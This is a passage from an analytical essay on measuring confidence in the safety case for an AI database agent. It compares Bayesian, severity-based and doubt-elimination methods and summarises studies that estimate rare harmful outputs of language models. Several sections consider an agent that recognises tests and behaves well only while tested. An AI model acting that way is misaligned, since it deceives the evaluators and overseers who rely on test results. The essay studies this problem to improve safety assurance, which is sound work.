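The weakest part of the method is the source of the 0.9. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, suggest two sources: a good record for earlier products of the same process, or checks known to catch a certain share of faults. For the first, Littlewood and Strigini had calculated that an observer with no prior opinion who sees n successes in n products should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 0.9 therefore takes eight successes, and nobody can be certain that those eight products were free of faults. Strigini and Povyakalo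 admit that few organisations have this sort of data. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, was still proposing experiments to validate the theory. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe confidence as a subjective judgement, preferably one that assessors reach by consensus.

For a language model on its own, a harm rate of exactly zero hardly makes sense, because ordinary sampling gives almost any word a tiny chance of being picked. Strigini and Povyakalo allow for a similar case by letting the "good" system have a very small failure rate instead of none. Such a rate would be acceptable over 1,000 database tasks, but perhaps not for a chatbot that answers billions of queries. Access controls are ordinary software that engineers can inspect, so high confidence seems easier to justify for the software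 around a model than for the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a similar design, in which a highly trustworthy monitor checks a less trusted main system.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 4% in these calculations is still a guess. Conservative Bayesian inference replaces it with whatever value makes the prediction worst.

Strigini and Povyakalo start from a prior with two lumps. One lump, with probability c, sits at a harm rate of zero, and c is the assessor's confidence. The other, with probability 1 − c, sits at a single harm rate q. After r clean runs, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next m runs are clean too:

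[ c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ᵐ ] / [ c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ʳ ]

The assessor then looks for the q that makes this lowest. The table shows the results for the agent, with a confidence of 0.9, 40 clean runs and 40 tasks to come.

| Harm rate if faulty | Probability that the agent is faulty, after the tests | Probability of a deletion in the next 40 tasks, if faulty | Overall probability of a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
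| 0.1% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 1.8% | 5.1% | 52% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 2.1% | 80% | 1.7% |
| 50% | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

An agent with a very high harm rate would have failed the tests, and one with a very low harm rate will probably cause no harm in the next 40 tasks. The worst-case harm rate lies between them, at about 1.8%. The assessor can therefore claim at least a 97.4% probability of completing the next 40 tasks without harm. For the next 1,000 tasks, the worst-case harm rate is about 0.3%, and the guaranteed probability falls to 91.5%.

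An assessor's real doubts would be spread over many harm rates, but Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst case is a single lump of doubt at one rate. They take any spread of harm rates and replace it with the one rate that would have had the same chance of passing the past tests. By Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages, the replacement has at most the same chance of passing the past and future runs together, so the prediction is the same or worse. Intuitively, tests weed out the worst agents from a mixed group, so the ones that pass are better on average than the original group. If all the agents are alike, testing cannot improve the group in this way.

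This makes the uniform prior less cautious than it looks. It spreads the 0.1 of doubt evenly over all harm rates, so a faulty agent fails on half its tasks on average. But 40 clean runs rule out most of those rates, and the probability of a deletion in the next 40 tasks is then 0.13%, a twentieth of the worst case.

The worst prior also depends on the question. The 5.1% in the table is too low to be a cautious estimate of the probability that the agent is faulty, because a harm rate of 0.1% gives 9.6%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always leads to unjustified optimism. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), whether a prior is conservative also depends on the observations and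 the statistical model.

### How a fleet's record supports its next period of use

Bloomfield and Rushby report that, with a confidence above 0.9, the worst-case prediction stays well above its floor if the failure-free record exceeds a tenth of the total flights. "Well above" seems generous, since at exactly a tenth the prediction is about 93% and the floor is 90%. Flight tests before certification fall far short of a tenth, since they provide perhaps 1,000 flights and aircraft of one type may make 100 million to a billion.

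They answer that, to begin with, regulators need enough confidence for just the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, rather than for the whole life of the type. If those months pass without a critical failure, the flights add to the evidence, which then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

The company could introduce its agent in the same way. The worst-case prediction depends only on the ratio of past to future runs, so 40 clean tests support a 97.4% probability of completing 40 real tasks without failure. The resulting 80 clean runs support the same probability for another 80 tasks, and so on. After ten doublings, the agent would have a record of about 41,000 clean runs. But each 97.4% covers only the next period, and the guaranteed probability at the start of getting through all ten periods is only about 90%.

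A single failure ends the process. It proves that the agent is faulty, and the assessor has no other information about how often a faulty agent fails. Strigini and Povyakalo say the cautious assumption is that it fails often. They see this as a merit, because people do withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. But this requires prompt reporting and honest investigation, and they take the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning that none of it works without a genuine safety culture.

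It also requires a small first period. A chatbot that everyone can use on its first day doesn't have one.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI models

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, that the tests resemble real use and that the system doesn't change.

Runs are not independent if the test tasks are near-copies of each other. Suppose the 40 tasks are really ten tasks with four trivial variants each, and the agent always handles all four variants of a task the same way. The testers then have only ten independent results, and the 95% bound on the harm rate rises from 7% to 24%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the worst-case method to results that may be correlated, so an assessor does not have to assume independence. Correlation also matters after release, because if a company sends the agent the same instruction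 every night, the agent will repeat any mistake that the instruction causes.

As for resemblance to real use, Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be much less reliable at one site than at another. AI developers have recently found a way to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes conversations that people had with earlier models, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply and checks the result. The developer can then publish the expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. Tool use is the hardest to simulate, because a faithful replay may require rebuilding whatever the tools acted on. For the database agent, the developer would have to restore the database as it stood on the day of each old task. Even a perfect replay would use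 old requests, and people may ask a new agent for different things.

The third assumption looks the least realistic. Aircraft types fly for decades, but AI developers replace or retrain models within months, and each new version needs its own record. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about repairs, which can introduce new faults of any severity. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the software for a long time without failure. They also found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so the old version's record can't simply carry over. However, if the company changes the model but keeps the same access controls, the confidence those controls provide still holds.

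### Estimating rare harmful behaviour

Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate the rates of harmful behaviour that ordinary tests of language models would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without tricks to get round their training. They compared each model's most likely reply with 10,000 random replies to the same request, and used an automated judge to mark the harmful ones.

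| Model | Requests with a harmful reply: most likely reply only | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many replies, the judge's mistakes start to matter. If it wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, about 63% of requests would show a "harmful" reply by accident. Errors at that rate can't explain the whole table, since the same judge found harmful replies to only 17.9% of the requests given to Olmo, but the worry about test oracles applies here too.

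Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate for the original is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

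An estimate based on an altered model can fail if that model rarely produces the kind of harmful reply the original would give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that a few such replies then get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable. For example, an altered database agent might delete records with an obvious command and almost never through a faulty merge, even if the original loses them through faulty merges.

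Other researchers estimate the probability of rare events in stages. For a one-in-a-thousand event, they can find the worst tenth of cases, then the worst tenth of those, then the worst tenth again, and multiply the three probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to ten open models and two frontier models to estimate how often prompts make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. The method was meant for events too rare for OpenAI's deployment simulation to measure well. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive sampling to a model's internal activations rather than to text, because text is hard to vary in small steps.

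Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They estimate the probability of a bad reply to each query in a test set, fit a line to the ten highest values on suitably transformed scales, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. They tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been badly wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

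Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when users ask for different things. This could matter greatly, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request innocently can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

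## Measuring support without prior probabilities

Most of the calculations so far need a prior, even if only a stated confidence that the system has no critical fault. Assessors who can't agree on a prior might hope to judge the evidence without one. The simplest way is to count instances. On Nicod's account, each black raven supports "all ravens are black", a raven of any other colour refutes it, and things that aren't ravens are irrelevant. "Every run of this agent is free of unapproved deletions" has the same form, so each of the 40 clean runs would support it.

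In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that if instances support a claim, and logically equivalent claims share their support, then a white shoe supports "all ravens are black". The shoe is an instance of "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", which is logically equivalent. Hempel accepted this conclusion. By the same reasoning, a clerk who deletes a record without approval provides evidence that the agent is safe, because it is one more unapproved deletion that the agent didn't make. Bayesians usually reply that the shoe does support the claim about ravens, but by a negligible amount, because so many things are neither black nor ravens.

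For an assessor, the more serious problem is that counting instances gives 40 easy tasks the same credit as 40 realistic ones.

### Popper's corroboration

Karl Popper addressed that problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934). He held that a claim deserves credit, which he called corroboration, only if it has survived tests that it could have failed, and that those tests must be sincere attempts to refute it. Testers who want to corroborate C should therefore look for tasks that might lead the agent to delete something, such as a request to merge two customers who share a name but live at different addresses.

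Popper denied that corroboration is a kind of probability. "The agent never deletes records without approval" rules out more than "the agent rarely does", so it is less probable and easier to refute. He thought scientists should prefer claims that are easier to refute. He also argued that universal laws have a probability of zero however much evidence supports them. The uniform prior had the same effect on C.

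Popper's account fits claims about rates less well. No result strictly contradicts "the harm rate is below 1%", because even ten deletions in 40 runs could happen by chance. He proposed that scientists agree to treat very improbable results as refutations, but they must still decide how improbable a result has to be.

Popper also held that corroboration describes a claim's past performance and predicts nothing, but the company wants to know about its next 1,000 tasks. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that, if Popper is right, a good test record is no reason to rely on a claim in future. Popper replied that it is rational to act on the best-tested claim available, but he still denied that the tests made it reliable. His reply is not much help to someone deciding whether to release an agent, since they could also release nothing.

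Nor did Popper fully escape priors. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he scored the severity of a test with a formula that, for the agent, is

[ P(E | C) − P(E) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E) ]

The realistic tasks score 0.25 and the easy ones 0.05, which ranks them correctly. But P(E) is an average over safe and unsafe agents, so calculating it requires a probability for C.

### Mayo's severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo restated Popper's idea in terms of the error rates of statistical tests. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work, she sets two conditions for good evidence. The result must fit the claim, and the test must have had a high probability of producing a worse fit if the claim were false. That probability is the severity with which the claim has passed the test.

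Take the claim that the agent's harm rate is below x. A worse fit would be at least one deletion in the 40 runs. If the claim is false, the harm rate is x or higher, and the agent that testers are least likely to catch has a rate of exactly x. With reliable logs, it completes all 40 runs cleanly with probability (1 − x)⁴⁰, so

severity = 1 − (1 − x)⁴⁰

| Claim about the harm rate | Severity after 40 clean runs | Severity after 80 clean runs | Probability after 40 clean runs, with a uniform prior |
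|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.2% | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.95 |
| Below 4% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Below 1% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Below 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The 40 runs are good evidence that the harm rate is below 7.2% but poor evidence that it is below 1%. A developer who reports severity has to calculate it for the exact claim in the safety case, and can't use a test that supports a weak claim to back a stronger one. The runs give no severity to C itself, which allows no unapproved deletions, because 40 runs would almost certainly miss a low enough harm rate.

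The last column is almost identical to the severity after 40 runs because the two formulas differ by only one run. This match depends on the uniform prior. An assessor who starts with 0.9 confidence that the agent has no fault, and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over all harm rates, ends up giving each of the four claims a probability above 0.99. Nearly all of that probability comes from the initial confidence, which is not part of the severity calculation.

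Many Bayesians think it is a mistake to ignore prior probabilities. Colin Howson made this objection using a medical test, and the disease test described earlier shows the problem. A healthy person would have tested negative 90% of the time, so after a positive result the claim "this person has the disease" has passed with a severity of 0.9, but its probability is about 9%. The same could happen with agents. Suppose that one in every hundred agents from some developer is free of faults and the rest have a harm rate of 7.2%. After an agent completes 40 clean runs, the claim that its harm rate is below 7.2% has a severity of 0.95 but a probability of 17%.

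Mayo replies that the 1% describes a population, and that how common a disease is has no bearing on how well the test probed the claim about this patient. This seems right if the question is whether the test did its job. But a doctor deciding whether to operate would be foolish to ignore how rare the disease is, and an assessor who knew about the other 99 agents would be foolish to ignore them.

Bayesians and Mayo also disagree about whether the testers' plan for when to stop should affect how the evidence is assessed. Suppose the testers see two deletions in 40 runs. If they planned to stop after 40 runs, "below 10%" has a severity of 0.78. If they planned to stop at the second deletion, which happened to come on the fortieth run, the severity is 0.91, because an agent with a 10% harm rate would usually have reached its second deletion sooner. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior either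 way, since the likelihoods differ only by a constant that cancels. Many Bayesians consider this an advantage, because the testers' intentions can't affect the agent. For Mayo, ignoring how testers decide when to stop means giving up control over how often they will be misled.

Clean runs count for almost nothing if the developers kept retraining the agent on the same 40 tasks, because the test's severity is then close to zero.

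An agent that recognises tests is a harder problem, because the formula assumes that the agent acts in tests as it does in real work. If it would behave well in every test and badly afterwards, the chance of a worse test result is about zero, and a million runs would not raise it. An assessor using Bayes' rule could assign, say, a one-in-five chance that an unsafe agent is like this and average over the possibilities. Mayo's method doesn't permit that average, so the claim that the agent is safe in real work remains untested until someone devises a test that such an agent would probably fail, perhaps by removing every sign that the run is a test.

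The stricter verdict seems better for judging the developer's evidence, because the one-in-five figure is a guess, and a developer who wants a lower figure can guess lower.

### Cohen's Baconian probability

L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, cared more about the variety of tests a claim had passed than about their number. He took the idea from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that merely listing positive instances leads to conclusions based on too few facts. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, retells Cohen's favourite example. Karl von Frisch wanted to know whether bees can tell colours apart, so he checked whether they would return to a transparent source of sugar on a piece of blue cardboard. They might have been following its shape or smell, so he varied those too.

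Cohen turned this into a general procedure. Researchers in a field list the circumstances that can falsify claims of the kind they study, with the most damaging first. Test 1 varies the first circumstance, test 2 varies the first two together, and so on up to test n. If the last test a claim passes is test i, its Baconian probability is i|n, read as "i out of n".

For AI agents, the list might be the kind of task, the state of the database and whether there are signs that the run is a test. The 40 runs varied only the task, so C gets 1|3. Another 30,000 runs on varied tasks would leave the grade at 1|3, because repeating a test can't show that a claim holds in a new kind of circumstance. Repetition can lower the grade, though, if it shows that an earlier pass was a mistake.

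Cohen treated statistical claims similarly. A larger sample justifies more confidence in an estimate such as "the harm rate is below 7.2%", but the Baconian grade depends on whether the estimate holds up in different parts of the population, which for the agent could mean different departments or times of year. The distinction is useful for AI tests because developers can easily add runs without making the sample more varied.

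Cohen meant these grades only as ranks. A claim at 2|3 has more support than a similar claim at 1|3, but not twice as much, and he thought that grades from different fields could hardly be compared. He considered and rejected counting the tests a claim had passed, partly because some circumstances matter far more than others. For instance, whether a bird is mating probably affects its plumage more than the temperature does.

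### Eliminative argumentation and five doubts about the agent

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute brought Cohen's idea into safety engineering and measured confidence by counting. They argue that people gain confidence in a claim by identifying reasons to doubt it and removing them. If people have found n reasons and removed i of them, their confidence is i out of n, written i|n. A score of 0|n means that nobody has removed any of the doubts yet, not that the claim is false. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

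A confidence map is a diagram of the doubts about a claim. Its builder starts with the claim and writes the reasons to doubt it underneath. Evidence that answers a doubt goes below that doubt, followed by any reasons to distrust the evidence or what people infer from it. The builder continues until reaching a statement so obvious that no further doubt is credible. Only the doubts at the bottom count towards the score, because they determine whether the doubts above them are resolved.

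Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, work through the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs of user trials showed no errors. The bottom of the map lists six doubts about this evidence. Four are marked as removed: that the experts reviewed an old design, that their review process was poor, that the logs were inaccurate, and that there were too few trials. The other two, that the users were not typical and that the conditions were not typical, are still open, so the score is 4|6.

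A list for the database agent could look like this:

| Reason to doubt C despite the clean logs | Developers' reply | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| The logs missed some deletions | Engineers compared the database before and after every run | Yes |
| The testers ran a different version | The version number matches the one the company will use | Yes |
| The testers discarded runs that crashed | The results include every run that the testers started | Yes |
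| The tasks were easier than real work | The testers picked them at random from last year's requests | Yes |
| The agent recognised the test and behaved better than usual | None so far | No |

The score is 4|5. Under this method, the clean runs count only because, together with the replies, they remove particular reasons for thinking that the agent is unsafe.

If nobody can remove the fifth doubt, the developers have to change the system or the claim. Goodenough and colleagues describe a system that sometimes fails in the cold. Its makers could fix it or claim only that it works above freezing. The company could likewise block deletions in the database's access controls, or claim only that the agent is safe when a person checks its changes before they take effect. Popper disliked amendments that protect a scientific theory by making it harder to refute. Such amendments do less harm in engineering,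 provided the company actually restricts the system's use to match the narrower claim.

### Doubts of unequal weight

One objection to counting is that some doubts matter more than others. If the developers had instead removed the doubt about test recognition and left the one about the version number, the score would still be 4|5, but the evidence would be much better. They could also add 90 trivial doubts, remove them all and report 94|95.

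Goodenough and colleagues accepted in 2012 that their numbers ought to reflect how likely or important each doubt is, and left the problem for later work. They also showed that the score depends on how someone sets out the argument. They imagined a program with four blocks of code and asked whether any block contains an error that makes the program fail every time that block runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks. The score is 3|4 if the argument counts blocks, but 1|2 if it counts paths, because the program has only two possible paths and the test covers one of them. They concluded that nobody should compare scores between arguments, and that the open doubts are more interesting than the score.

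Even so, they proposed combining the counts for subclaims into a count for the claim above, after removing duplicates. Graydon objects that this isn't Cohen's measure. Cohen's grades are rankings, so adding them would be like adding a runner's finishing positions in two races to get a distance. Cohen's ranking also leads to a very different result for the agent. If the five doubts are ranked by importance, with test recognition first, the developers have failed at the first step and their grade is 0|5. Graydon recommends renaming the counting version and carefully studying whether it is valid.

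Bayesians can handle unequal doubts more easily. James Hawthorne argued in 1993 that Bayesian induction is itself a form of elimination, because discredited explanations lose probability to the ones that remain. Suppose an assessor who has seen the clean logs gives C a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the five ways in the table that an unsafe agent could have produced them. Ruling out any four of the five gives a count of 4|5, but the new probability of C depends on how much probability those four had. If each of the five had 0.1, C rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. If test recognition had 0.3 and the others 0.05 each, C rises only to 0.63 when the assessor rules out the other four, but to 0.91 when the assessor rules out test recognition and three of the others.

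The difficulty is that someone has to supply the 0.3 and the 0.05, even if software does the arithmetic. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve ways of calculating confidence, five of which used networks of linked probabilities based on Bayes' rule. They found examples in which three of those five gave implausible results.

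Some practitioners use a rougher scale. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) grade their confidence that a doubt has been removed as unknown, low, moderate or high. For the doubt that a sorting routine contains a defect, they allow moderate confidence from code inspection and unit tests together, and more if engineers also produce a formal proof. They leave the grade to engineering judgement, and ask whoever assigns it to explain why the combined evidence justifies it. This scale allows for evidence seldom removing a doubt completely, but it doesn't give some doubts more weight than others.

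Goodenough and colleagues objected that probabilities can hide the progress made by testing. In their example, each block of a four-block program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error. The test raises the probability that the program has no errors only from 0.996 to 0.999, while their score rises from 0|4 to 3|4. The objection is fair if we look only at the posterior, but a likelihood ratio does show the progress. An error somewhere in the program would have escaped the test about a quarter of the time, so the ratio is about 4.

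### Doubts that nobody has listed

The table of five doubts omits at least the possibility that the agent is unsafe and passed the tests by luck. Adding this doubt changes the score from 4|5 to 4|6, though nothing about the agent or the tests has changed. If nobody had raised it and the developers had resolved the doubt about test recognition, the safety case would have scored 5|5, which Goodenough and colleagues call "total" confidence.

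They compare this to hazard analysis, where engineers can only work with the hazards they have found, and they argue that every safety case is open to revision whether or not its writers admit it. Diemert and colleagues write that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the subclaims fully support the top claim with the question of whether anyone has missed a doubt. Someone then has to argue that the list is complete, perhaps on the grounds that experienced people used a systematic method, and some doubt will still remain.

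The side-claim that the insulin pump's hazard log contains every credible hazard raises much the same problem. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe an eliminative argument as one that refutes every reason why the top claim could be false. It can't do that unless the list of reasons is complete. They compare the search for doubts to falsification in science, but they use it to challenge an ordinary positive argument instead of replacing one.

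Bayes' rule lets an assessor reserve some probability for doubts that nobody has thought of. If the assessor gives 0.5 to C, 0.08 to each of the five listed explanations and 0.1 to "something else", then ruling out all five raises C only to 0.83. This keeps a perfect score from looking like certainty. But the 0.1 is a guess about the unknown, and an assessor who lacks imagination will probably make it too small.

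Mayo's method has a similar gap. Severity precisely measures the doubt about whether a result was due to luck, but only if the logs, the tasks and the agent's behaviour in tests are all sound. Mayo expects people to check such assumptions separately, and the list of doubts is a convenient way to do this.

### How the verdicts on the agent compare

This table shows how each method responds to new information about the agent. It uses the same estimates as before for the second set of runs and for the engineers' report on the access controls.

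| New information | Bayes' rule | Severity | Count of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 more clean runs of the same kind | C rises from 0.83 to 0.85 | "Below 1%" rises from 0.33 to 0.55 | Stays at 4\|5 |
| Access controls block every unapproved deletion | C rises from 0.83 to 0.98 | C passes with 0.9 | Rises to 5\|5 |
| The developer's earlier agents were all safe | The prior for C rises | No change | Stays at 4\|5 |

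All three methods rank the report on the access controls above more runs of the same kind. More runs can't test C itself with any severity, and they don't address the one remaining doubt, which is whether the agent behaves differently after the tests. The report does address it, because a change in behaviour no longer matters if the database refuses the agent's deletions. Assessors should therefore give the developers the same advice whether or not they trust priors.

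The 0.9 in the severity column is weaker than it looks because it relies on the assessor's estimate that inspectors would wrongly approve faulty access controls 10% of the time, and nobody has measured that rate. Severity works best for repeated tests with calculable error rates, but much of a safety case consists of inspections, reviews and design arguments, which don't have known error rates.

The methods differ on how much extra test runs add. For the claim that fewer than one task in 5,000 goes wrong, doubling the successful runs from 15,000 to 30,000 raises the severity from 0.95 to 0.998, and it would also raise a Bayesian's confidence. Goodenough and colleagues say that once 15,000 successful tests have removed the doubt that a system might fail more than once in 15,000 tests, another 15,000 add nothing, which is hard to accept given these increases. Counting the doubts removed works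 better as a check on the variety of the evidence than as a measure of its amount.

They disagree most about track records. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" rested on its track record, and either assessing the severity of the tests or listing the doubts would have shown how little the safety case added to that record. But a company choosing between two agents with identical test results would be unwise to ignore that one developer's last five agents deleted records. It seems sensible to judge the safety case by the doubts it removes and the severity of its tests, and to consider the track record when deciding about release.

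### Experience with eliminative argumentation

BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and medical devices, adopted eliminative argumentation to change how its engineers write safety cases. According to its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the company asks engineers to record every doubt about a system's safety and to argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find faults.

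The most detailed public example concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Its beams carry enough energy to damage the machine if they stray, so a protection system must detect the problem and remove the beams within 400 microseconds. In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, Millet, Diemert and colleagues describe how four safety engineers who had never worked on the system built an eliminative argument for it in about three months, using 92 working days. The argument has 509 parts, 105 of which are doubts. CERN's experts confirmed that ten of those doubts exposed real risks that nobody had dealt with.

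Finding ten confirmed risks is impressive, given that skilled people had spent more than a decade developing the system. But no second team analysed the same system in another way, so the result doesn't show that eliminative argumentation was the reason. Four engineers new to the system might have found some of the ten risks with any structured method. Several team members also worked for Critical Systems Labs, which developed the software they used to write the argument.

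Unresolved doubts also help engineers explain the sources of risk to managers, regulators and customers, according to Millet and colleagues, who cite Simon Diemert and Jeffrey Joyce's earlier account of using the method. A percentage would be less useful because it does not identify a problem to fix. Engineers have relaxed the method's rules in practice. The original did not allow subclaims to support a claim directly, but Diemert and colleagues found it useful to split complicated claims into simpler ones, as ordinary safety cases do.

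These reports come mostly from people who chose the method and like it. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed people who work on real assurance cases, because little was known about how anyone assesses confidence in practice.

Some evidence suggests that the writers of assurance cases miss many doubts. Viger, Murphy and colleagues used generative AI to produce 171 doubts about two industrial assurance cases, one nuclear and one automotive. The developers of those cases confirmed 25% of them, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. Someone had to spend time reading and rejecting the rest, but 43 valid objections is a lot for two arguments written by professionals.

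## Kinds of objection to a safety argument and how they are found

Critics can object to the agent's safety case in several ways. They might report that the agent wiped a customer's records at another company, which is direct evidence against C. They might argue that the agent recognised the tests, so the clean runs prove little. Or they might discover that the testers discarded the runs that crashed, so the reported result of 40 clean runs out of 40 was wrong. The developers would need to answer each objection differently. The philosopher John Pollock developed much of the theory that distinguishes these kinds of objection.

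### Pollock on reasons that can lose their force

Much ordinary reasoning is good without being deductive. Pollock's survey *Defeasible Reasoning* describes how many philosophers came to accept this from the 1960s, having previously thought that good reasoning had to be deductive. Someone who sees a grey-looking wall has good reason to believe that it is grey, but the wall may be white and badly lit. Pollock calls such a reason defeasible, meaning that it justifies a belief until the person learns something that defeats it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the word in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock's theory developed an idea of Roderick Chisholm's.

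You can reasonably give up the conclusion of a defeasible argument while still accepting all its premises, which you can't do with a deductive argument. For example, a traveller who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black one in Australia. The conclusion is false, but every swan seen earlier was still white. Similarly, the agent may turn out to be unsafe even though all 40 runs were clean.

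### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Pollock imagines an ornithologist, Herbert, who says that not all swans are white. Herbert could be mistaken, but his statement is a reason to deny the traveller's conclusion. For the agent, the report of wiped records at another company is a rebutting defeater for C.

An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the reason to the conclusion. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom everyone trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement removes the reason for believing Herbert, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives another example, an object that looks red under a red light. The object would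 look red under that light whatever its colour, so the light undercuts the inference that it is red without suggesting that it is some other colour. An agent that recognises tests is a close parallel, because its test logs would be clean whether or not it was safe.

Pollock thought that these two kinds could account for all defeaters. Safety engineers also speak of undermining defeaters, which are objections to the evidence itself. An example is the discovery that the testers discarded the runs that crashed. In Pollock's scheme, "the 40 runs were clean" is a conclusion drawn from log files, so an objection to it is a rebutting or undercutting defeater one step earlier in the argument. The separate name is still useful because the people who have to answer an undermining defeater are usually the ones who kept the records.

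Whether an objection undermines the evidence or undercuts the step to C can depend on how the developers word their evidence. Suppose the objection is that the logs missed some deletions. If the evidence is "no records were deleted", the objection undermines it. If the evidence is "the logs show no deletions", it is still true, and the objection undercuts the step to C.

### What an undercutting defeater does to the probabilities

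Pollock describes an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt that the premise would be true only if the conclusion were true. In the agent example, it is a reason to doubt that the logs would be clean only if the agent were safe. This is close to saying that P(E | not C), the probability of clean logs if the agent is unsafe, is higher than the assessor thought.

The assessor had set P(C) at 0.5, P(E | C) at 0.95 and P(E | not C) at 0.2, which gave a posterior of 0.83. Now suppose that 53% of unsafe agents would recognise the tests and behave well. Their logs would be clean 95% of the time, and those of the other unsafe agents 20% of the time, as before:

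P(E | not C) = 0.53 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.2 = 0.6

P(C | E) = 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.61

The posterior falls from 0.83 to 0.61, although nobody has seen the agent do harm. If every unsafe agent would recognise the tests, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the posterior would return to the prior, 0.5. A purely undercutting defeater can't push the posterior below the prior, because it only removes support that the evidence gave.

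A rebutting defeater can make C more likely to be false than true. If the report of wiped records is 20 times as likely when C is false as when it is true, the odds of C drop from 4.75 to 0.24 and its probability drops to 0.19.

An undermining defeater makes the evidence uncertain. Suppose the assessor now thinks there is a 30% chance that at least one of the 40 runs showed an unapproved deletion. If at least one did, the probability of C is only 0.06, compared with 0.83 if none did. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's method takes the weighted average of these probabilities, which is 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.06, or 0.60.

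Real objections often both undercut the evidence for a claim and count against the claim itself. Learning that this agent can recognise tests undercuts its test results, but it may also be a reason to think the agent unsafe, if agents with that ability misbehave more often. To separate the two effects, the assessor can ask how the discovery would change the probability of C if there were no test results. If the probability would stay at 0.5, the discovery only undercuts the test results.

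### Objections that Bayes' rule doesn't capture

A record of only the new posterior omits the kind of objection that caused it. A customer complaint that is three times as likely if the agent is unsafe would also lower the probability of C from 0.83 to 0.61. But the developers should investigate a complaint, whereas for test recognition they need a different kind of test or a safeguard that works regardless.

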